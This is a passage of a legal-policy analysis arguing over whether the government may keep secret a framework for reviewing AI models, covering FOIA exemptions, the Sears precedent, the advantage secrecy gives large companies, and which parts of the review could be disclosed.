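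The government's answer about its legal authority is particularly weak because it pointed to the draft executive order, which has no legal force. If signed, the order could direct federal officials, but it could not by itself give the government powers over private companies that Congress had not granted.

The government's case for withholding the framework is stronger under the national-security exemption than under the exemption for internal deliberations. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies cannot use the deliberations exemption to hide policies they have adopted, which should help Protect Democracy if the seven pages are the final text. The national-security exemption has no such limit, and judges rarely overrule officials on what would endanger the country. The government could therefore lose on the deliberations exemption and still keep the whole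 document secret.

The Freedom of Information Act also requires agencies to publish their general policies. An agency that fails to publish a policy may not use it against anyone without actual notice of it. A developer that never saw the framework might rely on this rule, but a valid national-security exemption would defeat that argument too.

Secrecy also gives large companies an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the big companies have read the framework and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company can design its next model to pass the review, while a small one has to guess what the review requires. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the government to publish the text.

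Some secrecy about test questions is justified, since questions about weapons could help someone build one, and developers could train their models to pass any questions they had seen. But those reasons do not justify withholding the legal authority for the review, the name of the official who decides, or the way to contest a decision. If AI grades the tests, the government could also disclose that fact and the grader's error rates without revealing the questions.
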